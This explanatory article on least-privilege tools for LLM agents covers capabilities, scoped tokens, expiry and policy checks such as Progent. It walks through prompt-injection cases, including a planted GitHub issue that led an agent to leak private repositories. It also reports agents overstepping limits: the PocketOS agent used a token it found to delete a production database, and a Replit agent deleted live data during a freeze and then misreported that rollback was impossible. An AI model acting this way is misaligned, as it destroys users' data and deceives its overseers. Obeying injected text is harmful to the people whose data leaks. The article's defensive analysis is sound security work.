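# Least-Privilege Tools for LLM Agents: Limiting Access to One Object and Revoking It After Use

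## What does an agent hold when it is given a tool?

A large language model (LLM) produces text. In an LLM agent, ordinary software treats some of that text as requests for action and carries them out, for example by opening a file, querying a database or sending a message. Each kind of action that the software offers the model is a tool. A least-privilege tool reaches only the objects and permits only the operations that the task requires, and it stops working once the task no longer needs it. The principle is half a century old in computer security, but its application to agents is recent because agents had little to access until recently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP),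 a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A growing share of those tools take actions.

An office assistant works in a store of 500 documents, with read, write and share operations available. A user asks it to revise document 17 and then share it once with a named client. The task needs little access, but what the assistant could do while carrying it out depends on how the tools are built, as a single tool call shows.

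### The tool loop

The planner is the language model, which proposes tool calls. The runtime is the software around the model that shows it the tools, checks its calls and executes them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The loop begins when the runtime sends the planner the user's request along with each tool's name, a description of what it does, and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes. The share tool might take a document number and a recipient's address. The planner returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, for instance "read" and "17". The runtime extracts the arguments, checks whether the call is allowed, and dispatches it to the service that will carry it out. The service returns a result, here the text of document 17. The runtime adds that text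 to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the planner, which can now propose a revision. The loop ends when the planner replies without requesting a tool.

The planner receives a tool's schema and results, but never the code behind it. It also doesn't need the password or access token that the runtime uses to log in to the document store. Strictly speaking, the planner holds only text, and the runtime holds the permission. But if the runtime executes every well-formed request, the planner can in effect do whatever the runtime's credentials allow.

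What an agent can do with a tool therefore depends largely on the check between proposing a call and dispatching it. The loop on Anthropic's page has no such check; the application takes the arguments and runs the operation, and a developer who wants a permission check has to write one. The Model Context Protocol's tool specification is stricter, requiring servers to validate inputs and control access and recommending that a human be able to refuse any call. It also lets a server vary its list of tools with the permissions sent with the request, so the planner need not see tools outside those permissions. Surapani and colleagues state the general rule that the model's output is an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself.

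The check also has to be somewhere it can stop a call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the developer's application receives any reply. A check inside the application would be too late to stop those calls.

### Opening by name and opening by capability

The check should let through only what the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can harm only what it can reach. The principle also helps whoever investigates a misuse afterwards, because fewer programs could have committed it. Teachers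 still use the paper's design principles, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the original pages for a university course.

Two other principles from the same list apply to tools. The first is to refuse access by default and grant it only for a stated reason. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. The second is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result has to be updated when permissions change.

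Least privilege concerns how much permission a program has, not how the program should refer to the things it may use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) showed that this second question can matter just as much. Hardy's story, which he calls nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also recorded statistics in (SYSX)STAT, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One day a user gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

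The obvious fixes all fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to files in it. A special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The Tymshare engineers added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and some of these did not involve files. The rule for opening a file had also grown complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote it down.

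Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He coined the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The trick works through ambient authority, which is permission that comes from who the program runs as and applies to any object it can name. In Hardy's case, the user supplied only a name, and the compiler's own permissions provided the access.

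His remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and permits certain operations on it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. The user would hand over another for the debugging file, and could hand over only what the user already had. In Hardy's words, "The capability both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there." Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" to an object. (In AI research the word usually means a skill of the model. The security term has nothing to do with that.)

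Unix and similar operating systems use both ambient authority and capabilities to control access to files. When a program opens a file by its path, it uses ambient authority: it supplies a name that anyone could type, and the system checks the identity of the user for whom the program runs. If the file opens, the system returns a small number that the program uses for all later reading and writing. This number is a handle, the identifier through which a program uses a capability. It refers to an entry in a table that the system keeps and the program cannot edit. The entry records which file is open and whether the program may read it or write to it, so the program cannot gain permission for the billing file by changing the number.

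Some LLM tools already use handles. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to keep state between calls now creates a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The handle is text in a conversation, so it gets copied into logs, summaries and messages. For servers that authenticate their callers, the specification therefore warns that "a handle is a name, not a capability": the server should check the caller's authorization every time it receives the handle. If a server does not authenticate callers, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the specification advises making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

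*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a runtime monitor for coding agents that treats the planner as untrusted. PORTICO issues handles that refer to records kept by the runtime, and each record ties its handle to one task, period, resource, privilege and effect. Such a handle is closer to a Unix file descriptor, which refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps, than to a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. This seems the right model for a planner, because a handle that leaks or stays in the conversation permits nothing without a live record.

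The scope of such a record is the set of objects, operations and argument values for which the capability is valid. Argument values are easy to overlook. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. A list of allowed tools can include the payment tool and still let the planner fill in any recipient. The permissions that online services commonly issue have the same weakness. Many are issued under OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act in another. A typical OAuth permission is "files.read", and Surapani and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify the relevant documents, limit the number of calls or expire when the task is complete. A fitting scope for the assistant would be permission to read and write document 17 and to share it once, with the client's address already filled in.

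### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

An agent's source code does not determine in advance which operations it will need, because the sequence of calls depends on the text in the conversation. The same runtime and model serve a user who wants document 17 revised and a user who wants a summary of the other 499. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, wrote files at particular places in its code, so a programmer could in principle have attached the right capability at each one, though finding them all would have been tedious. Surapani and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the service account, an identity that companies give to software, ordinarily a stable program that uses resources known beforehand.

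A developer who cannot predict which calls an agent will make is tempted to permit them all. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream implementations roughly do this by authorizing once per session and writing every tool from every connected server into the model's instructions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the whole visible tool set as the agent's standing authority, which seems fair wherever the runtime executes whatever the planner proposes.

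Data can also steer the planner. Tool results enter the same conversation as the user's instructions, and in an attack called prompt injection, the model may follow a sentence in a document as if the user had written it. Suppose document 17 includes text pasted from an outside email, with an instruction for any assistant reading it to share document 212 with a certain address. The planner may then propose that call. If the assistant's account covers the whole store, the runtime dispatches the call, because the request is well formed and the account is allowed to share document 212. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because untrusted content acts with the human user's authority.

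The agent is more exposed than the compiler in one respect, because Tymshare's user had to put a file name into a slot meant for file names, while an attacker on an agent only needs to get text into its input. Santos-Grueiro lists many places where that text could be: repository files, issue reports, retrieved documentation, the descriptions of the tools themselves, and misleading tool output. A planner can also make an unwanted call without any attacker, for example by misreading "17" as "71", and a narrow scope stops that call in the same way.

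Capabilities would only partly solve the agent's problem, though Hardy thought they would solve the compiler's. His solution also required the compiler to state which capability it was using for each write, and fixed code can get this right every time. A planner chooses among its handles by reading text, so injected text can lead it to misuse a handle it legitimately holds. The outside email could still get the assistant to write nonsense into document 17, but not to share document 212, because the assistant would have no handle for that document.

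### How much, and for how long

With a narrow scope in place, the runtime makes a grant, a record that gives the planner a capability for a stated purpose and period, and shows the planner a handle for document 17. The planner reads the document, proposes a revision, and then proposes the share. The runtime checks the recipient and dispatches the call. After that, the planner no longer needs the right to write, because the user asked for the revision to come before the sharing, and its right to share is used up. A runtime that authorizes once per session would still leave both rights in force until the session closed.

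How much an agent can reach and how long it can reach it are separate questions, and a system can limit one well and the other badly. A handle for document 17 alone might work for a year, while a login to all 500 documents might expire in a minute, which is still long enough to share many of them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) points out that when agents carry old approvals from one task to the next, a grant that was minimal when issued can become excessive once the circumstances that justified it have passed. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered checks also applies to standing grants, which are a kind of remembered check.

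Setting the scope and deciding when to revoke the capability also require different information. Someone who knows what the task needs can define the scope before the task starts, as a list of objects, operations and argument values. The right time to revoke the capability, making it unusable, may depend on an event during the task, such as the share being sent. The runtime needs confirmation of that event from a source it trusts. It can't rely on the planner's statement that it still needs the document, because the document's contents may have prompted that statement.

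## How do broad tools turn one bad instruction into wide damage?

The instruction hidden in document 17 was invented, but security researchers have staged almost the same leak on GitHub, where many programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger's issue can lead an agent to publish data from private repositories.

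### A request to look at open issues

The researchers prepared an account with several private repositories and one public one, which held a simple Pacman game. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the account through GitHub's MCP server, and placed an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository. The user then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at that repository's open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public one. The pull request publicly exposed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the name of a private project. The leak harmed nobody because the researchers had set up the repositories for the test. We can't tell from one published run how often such an attack would succeed.

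The task only needed permission to read the issues of one repository, but GitHub's server can give an agent far more access. Users often connect it with a classic token, a password-like string that lets software act for them, and the token's "repo" scope covers every repository the user can reach. With such a token, the server offers about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If a developer can reach 50 repositories, the agent has 800 combinations of write tool and repository, none of which it needs to look at open issues.

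Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have refused the first read of a private repository. Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. (Approval has other weaknesses too: security advisories describe cases where it did not cover the action that the software then executed.)

As a remedy, Invariant Labs propose a runtime rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository named in each call with the one named in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. Once the agent had read the Pacman issues, its first attempt to open a private repository would have failed. Invariant Labs were promoting their own software for enforcing such rules, but the logic is simple enough to judge without trusting the vendor. The rule doesn't restrict which operations the agent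 can perform, so the planted issue could still have led it to open a nonsensical pull request on the Pacman repository. A read-only handle for that repository's issues would have prevented this. The rule also relies on each call naming a repository, so a tool that searched the whole account at once would need a separate rule.

An earlier expiry would have done little here, because the leak happened while the agent was still working on the user's task. Any time limit long enough to finish that task would not yet have expired.

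More than a year later, the same pattern appeared in one of GitHub's own products. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security found a weakness in Agentic Workflows, a feature that automates repository tasks with AI. Again, an attacker could extract private data by posting a single crafted issue on a public repository.

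### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the company's system. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the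 volume, which held the production database.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed a staging deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it made a call, but the guess is plausible. If the token had been confined to staging, the call would have failed.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars whose reservations were missing from the system. He wrote his account before the outcome was clear. Railway later recovered the database, according to the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, so the lasting damage was disruption rather than data loss.

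Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

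Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens would have helped in some arrangements, but his list doesn't fully answer Crane because it sorts those tokens by the place they reach, and Crane's complaint was also about operations. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token for managing them had to reach production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token would have been blocked from deleting a volume there. (Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, designed for outside applications.) The job called for a token limited by both operation and object, one that could only add or remove domains on a named service. Such a token could not have deleted the volume, wherever it was.

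Expiry could also have stopped it. Changing a domain is an occasional job, and a token that expired when the job was done would have been useless to the agent that found it later. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived. Neither account gives its age, but it was evidently still valid during a task unrelated to domains.

The case also shows why a list of an agent's tools can understate what the agent can do. This agent had no tool for deleting volumes, but it could read files on the user's machine and send requests over the network, so it could use any credential it found. Railway already had an MCP server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and asks the user to choose the projects they cover. Abdelwahab says that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only of requests that pass through the server. An agent with a broad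 token on disk can bypass it, much as this one bypassed the safeguards on Railway's dashboard. Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on the dashboard. This gives people time to notice a mistake but doesn't limit what the token can do.

Replit, another maker of coding agents, had a similar failure in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that its agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying the product. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

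Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Development work needs only a development database, so limiting the agent's access to that one would have kept the live data out of reach. Masad soon announced an automatic separation of the two databases. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes before the deletion. A freeze should revoke write access, since nobody needs to write to a live database while it lasts. This one left the agent's write permission in place, and the agent ran its commands anyway.

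### Stolen tokens from a website chat

In the third case, the model's behaviour hardly mattered. Drift is an AI chat agent that the company Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Many customers had given it OAuth tokens for Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens from it. The tokens worked without the chat agent, so the intruder did not have to trick it.

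Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The thief exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and access keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

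Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services to websites, published a detailed account of its losses. It used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. With the stolen credential, the thief could list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and read the text of its support cases. The thief first logged in on the evening of 12 August and returned over the following days to count records and study the system's limits. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found that the stolen text contained 104 of its own API tokens, the keys that customers' software uses to call its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

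To pass on a visitor's message, Drift needs permission to create a contact record and perhaps to check whether the visitor is already a client. It probably does not need to read the text of old support cases. Without that permission, a stolen token would not have given the thief the case text or the 104 keys in it. The thief would still have held a token for every customer whose tokens Drift stored, because limiting what each token can do does not reduce the number a vendor keeps in one place.

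It is less clear whether expiry would have limited the damage. The intruder made the first large retrieval from Cloudflare's support cases about 21 hours after first logging in, and the full export about four and a half days after that login. If the stolen access token had expired within hours, Cloudflare might have avoided both. But the intruder had also taken refresh tokens. An access token opens the records, and a refresh token obtains new access tokens without asking the customer again, so shortening the life of access tokens achieves little while the refresh token still works. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. This is better than never replacing them, but a credential stolen just after a replacement would still work for nearly a week, longer than the four and a half days this intruder needed.

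Some companies had already limited or ended Drift's access, though not in anticipation of this attack. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which in its judgment greatly reduced the risk to customer data. According to the same notice, Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, so any Secureworks token the intruder had copied by then should have stopped working by August. Surveys suggest that few companies are this careful to remove access they no longer use.

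The intruder used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that only accounts specifically set up to work with Drift were exposed, so the intruder could not reach other mailboxes at the same companies. Access was limited by mailbox, which is much coarser than limiting it to a single message, but the limit held even though the intruder had the tokens.

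### Do narrower permissions go with fewer incidents?

News reports cover cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often broad access does no harm or how often narrow access fails to prevent it. In a survey published in 2026 by Teleport, which sells access-control software, 76% of respondents whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed reported incidents, compared with 17% of those who applied least-privilege controls.

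About 200 people answered, and a gap of 59 percentage points is too wide to be due to chance unless one of the groups was very small. But the survey shows only a correlation. Organizations that restrict their AI systems probably take more care over security in general, and some may have fewer agents at work and so fewer occasions for an incident. Incidents could also influence the answers, since someone whose agent has just deleted a database has a good reason to describe its access as excessive. Teleport also sells the kind of control that its survey results support. The figures fit what happened at PocketOS and Cloudflare, but they don't show how many incidents an organization would avoid by narrowing its tools.

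## How is a tool limited to one object?

The office assistant can read, write or share any of 500 documents, which makes 500 × 3 = 1,500 pairs of an operation and an object. Revising document 17 and sharing it with the client needs three of those pairs: read 17, write 17 and share 17. A well-limited set of tools would give the planner only these three.

The count is illustrative and doesn't measure risk. Reading the canteen menu counts the same as sharing the payroll. The count also ignores a call's other arguments. "Share 17" counts as one pair, but if the planner can choose the recipient, an instruction hidden in the document could make it share the document with any email address. The share tool is narrow only when both the document and the recipient are fixed.

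### Levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege applies to an agent: the tool inventory, the invocation, the arguments, the data and delegation. Some of these levels are much more useful than others for the office assistant.

Narrowing the inventory means hiding tools from the planner. This is easy to build, but it removes no access here, because the task needs all three tools and each can still reach all 500 documents. Surapani and colleagues identify this as a recurring weakness of current systems, which shorten the list of tools but leave each remaining tool as broad as before.

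At the invocation level, the runtime checks whether the current step needs the call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this for agents in which one model writes the whole plan before a separate component carries it out. If the plan is to work out a cost with a calculator and then email the result, the component carrying it out should have no access to the email tool during the calculation. For the office assistant, making one tool available at a time still leaves 500 pairs open at each step. It also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a planned call. In another of the paper's examples, the plan is to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it while following the plan.

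The argument level is where the 500 pairs at each step become one, because a limit there can fix the document.

Narrowing the data means returning less to the planner. Document 17 might end with an appendix of clients' phone numbers that the revision doesn't change. If the runtime removes the appendix before the planner reads the text, the planner can't later disclose those numbers by mistake.

Delegation concerns what a sub-agent receives when the first agent hands it part of the work. A sub-agent that proofreads document 17 needs to read it, and has no use for the right to share it. (Some systems enforce this with special delegation tokens.)

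Limiting a tool to one object mostly means restricting its arguments to that object. A developer can do this in the tool's signature, in a policy check inside the runtime, or in the credential that the service receives.

### In the signature

A tool's signature is its name and the list of arguments it takes. The runtime can set the document and the recipient itself and offer the planner tools that have no slot for either:

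```
grant = { document: 17, recipient: "client@example.com" }

tool read():         return store.read(grant.document)
tool revise(text):   store.write(grant.document, text)
tool share():        store.share(grant.document, grant.recipient)
```

The planner supplies only the new text, so it cannot request document 212 in a call. This is a very simple form of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

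A developer who wants to keep the argument visible can restrict it in the schema instead. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a tool's input schema use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, a standard notation for describing data, including "const", which limits an argument to a single value. This works only if some software rejects calls that don't match the schema, a check that isn't needed when the argument is removed.

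Signatures become awkward as tasks grow, because a task that covers forty documents would need 120 of these functions, and the planner would have to choose among them. The runtime can instead offer a single read tool that takes a handle, and look up that handle in its table of live grants. The planner can then choose among the forty documents but has no way to name any other document.

If the signature is the only limit, the code behind it still logs in to the store with a credential for all 500 documents. A bug in that code restores access to all of them, as does a second tool that can read the credential from disk, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token. The signature also doesn't limit how many times the tool is called. The user asked the assistant to share the document once, but the planner could write nonsense into the file and call `share()` again, and the client would receive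 that too. The runtime needs a counter to prevent this.

### In a policy check

The runtime can instead leave the tools as they are and test each call before dispatching it:

```
allow read(doc)          when doc == 17
allow write(doc, text)   when doc == 17
allow share(doc, to)     when doc == 17 and to == "client@example.com"
block everything else
```

A policy can be applied to existing tools without rewriting them, and it can express conditions that a signature can't, such as any amount below 100 or any address at one company. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for such rules and a program that enforces them.

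A Progent rule has four parts: whether it allows or forbids a call, the name of one tool, conditions on that tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, measure the length of a list, match text against a pattern, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". When the planner proposes a call, Progent first checks the forbidding rules for that tool and blocks the call if one matches. If none does, it checks the allowing rules and blocks the call unless one matches. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message to the planner. The default is a message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can continue its legitimate work.

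That check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. But a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the model proposes restricting posts to that account. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

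Policy updates are the weak point, because text in tool results can prompt both legitimate and malicious changes. Progent's current version compares each proposed policy with the one in force. The change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocks, and an expansion otherwise. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. For example, if the old policy lets the assistant share only document 17, but with anyone, then restricting the recipient to the client is a narrowing. Adding document 212 is an expansion, even if the same update restricts the recipient to the client, because the old policy blocks sharing document 212. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval, so the set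 of allowed calls cannot grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, chat, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

| How Progent handled the policy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
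| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a human approver would have had few decisions to make.

Most of the improvement comes from the first policy, which the model writes before the agent has read any untrusted text. The solver did not contribute to the 1.0% figure, because in that setting Progent accepted every expansion it detected. Shi and colleagues chose the setting to represent a careless user. When they rejected all expansions instead, attacks succeeded slightly less often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 review of such defences, objects that malicious tool results could cause Progent's updates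 to loosen the rules, and that its guarantees are only as good as the policies. The solver addresses the first problem when someone competent judges the expansions. It does not address the second, because it compares a new policy with the old one without checking whether the old one was right.

A cruder defence asks a model which tools the task needs and hides the others. It let more attacks through than Progent and reduced the agents' success at their own work, because it could only remove a tool entirely or leave it fully open, without restricting the arguments the tool accepts.

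The low figures mainly reflect limits on tools that change or send things. They do not show that an agent under Progent had narrow access to data, because Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task for this test. The researchers also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. This is reasonable, because no access rule can distinguish a good booking from a manipulated one when the task permits both, but it leaves mostly attacks that rules can catch. The reviewer in the 0% setting was an idealized user who never approved a malicious address. The agent ran on GPT-4o from August 2024, which followed planted instructions far more often than some later models. Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 6.8% with no defence and 0.5% with Progent, so the rules still helped, but there were fewer successful attacks to prevent.

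A policy check limits only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, so the user does not have to change the agent's code, but it then misses tools built into the agent. If the check is the only limit, the credential behind the tools also remains broad. The check tests a tool's name and arguments but does not verify what the tool does with them.

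### In the credential

The third place to fix the object is the credential, so that the service refuses everything else:

```
token = issuer.create(object: "documents/17",
                      operations: ["read", "write"],
                      expires: "10 minutes")

store.read("documents/17", token)     # accepted
store.read("documents/212", token)    # refused by the store
```

This limit holds even if the runtime has a bug or the agent gets the token and calls the store directly. In the GitHub experiment, a token that worked only for the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak from the private repositories, whatever the runtime checked.

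Such tokens work only if the service supports them, and the common standards do not make them the norm. The *Authorization* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) makes authorization optional and applies to servers that the agent reaches over the web. A server that runs locally and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, so the protocol does not limit what those credentials can access.

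For web servers, the specification builds on OAuth. A client must state the "resource" for which it wants a token, but that resource is the whole MCP server, not a single object such as document 17. This rule is meant to stop a token for one server from working at another. Permissions within the server come from OAuth scopes, which are labels that the server defines. A scope can be much broader than a task needs. The specification's examples, "files:read" and "files:write", don't name specific documents, which is the same weakness noted earlier in "files.read".

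Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. A server can specify which scopes a request requires, and the client should then ask for those. Otherwise, the client asks for every scope in the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. How narrow the initial token is then depends on how carefully someone compiled that list.

Scopes can also accumulate as a client works. Since the November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a client can start with few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a call. Under the current specification, the client should request both its earlier scopes and the new ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions needed for other operations. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a way to support long tasks, which may need more privileges as new information arrives. Keeping the earlier scopes saves the user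 from approving the same access repeatedly, but an assistant that has read one file and then needs to write one ends up with a token for both operations, even if it never needs to read again.

A server could define a scope for a single document, since the specification lets the server name its own scopes and determine which ones a call requires from the call's arguments. But under the union rule, an assistant that went through ten documents in turn would end up with a token for all ten, unless the client departed from the recommended procedure or started a fresh authorization for each document.

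The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details of a particular transaction instead of just a label. Surapani and colleagues consider it helpful but think the harder problem is turning a request in ordinary language into details that a service can enforce.

If the credential is the only limit, the service can identify the caller and the document the token covers, but usually not the reason for the call. A token that permits sharing document 17 normally permits sharing it with anybody. The service cannot detect that the user named one client, or that the instruction to use another address came from the document itself. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decision than a check close to the resource.

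For the document task, it makes sense to use all three. The tool's signature can keep the planner from choosing the document number or the recipient, a runtime rule can allow only one share, and the store can refuse any other document if the first two fail. If a service issues only broad tokens, the developer can put a gateway in front of it that keeps the broad token and accepts calls only for named documents. This helps only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

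### When the description is wrong

Progent did less well on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% without a defence. Most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

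Even an honest developer can publish a misleading description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing content to a file. It does this, but also sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a service that collects usage statistics. A company whose agent works on secret source code may not want to disclose even that. A fixed path in the signature, a policy that tests the path, or a token that covers only the right file would not prevent the disclosure, because the call is the one the user wanted and the disclosure happens inside the tool.

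This approach uses the tool's code and ignores its description. Before anyone uses the tool, an analysis program traces every route through the code and lists the effects the code could have, such as writing to files or sending data over the network. The server gives this list, called a synopsis, to the user's software. For the file tool, the synopsis shows that the content can reach both a file and the network. If the user's policy forbids network traffic while the agent handles sensitive code, the user's software refuses the call.

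A synopsis alone would block too much. The analysis can establish that the tool writes to some file, but the path isn't known until the tool is called, so the program has to treat every path as possible. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, code that checks the operation against a policy just before carrying it out. The user's software sends a policy with each call, such as one that allows writing only inside the project folder. The analysis program also confirms that the developer has wrapped every operation that needs it and that nothing in the tool can alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

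This combination was compared with no protection, a single sandbox around the whole server, and the synopsis alone in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Only the combination allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. The single sandbox blocked a settings-file change that the user had requested and let the hidden statistics through. The synopsis alone blocked every harmful version but also blocked the settings change.

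The six recorded sessions illustrate the idea but are too few to show much about how often it would work. The researchers added the hidden statistics to the tool themselves and supplied a suitable policy for every call, so they tested enforcement but not the harder task of choosing the policy. Their prototype handles tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make such analysis easier. They expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many MCP servers use. The approach also requires developers to change their tools, and users need proof that a remote server is running the code that the program analysed, because the server could otherwise supply a reassuring synopsis and run different code.

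### Shell commands, searches and aliases

A shell tool, which runs whatever command the planner writes, is hard to limit by its arguments because its only argument is a small program. A rule that permits any command beginning with `cat documents/17`, which prints document 17, also permits `cat documents/17; cat documents/212`, because the semicolon starts a second command. It also permits `cat documents/170`. A developer can tighten the rule to accept only the exact command, but then the shell tool is just a read tool for document 17. If the planner writes a script and runs it, the command contains only the script's name, so the rule can't check what the script does.

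Limiting what the command can affect while it runs works better. In the prototype by Adam and colleagues, a shell command runs in a temporary layer of the file system, where its writes are provisional. When the command ends, the software checks those writes against the policy. The prototype can also hide a file from a command. In one of the three scenarios, a user asks the agent to publish a project that contains a secret key, and the prototype can hide the file with the key so that the agent can still publish the rest.

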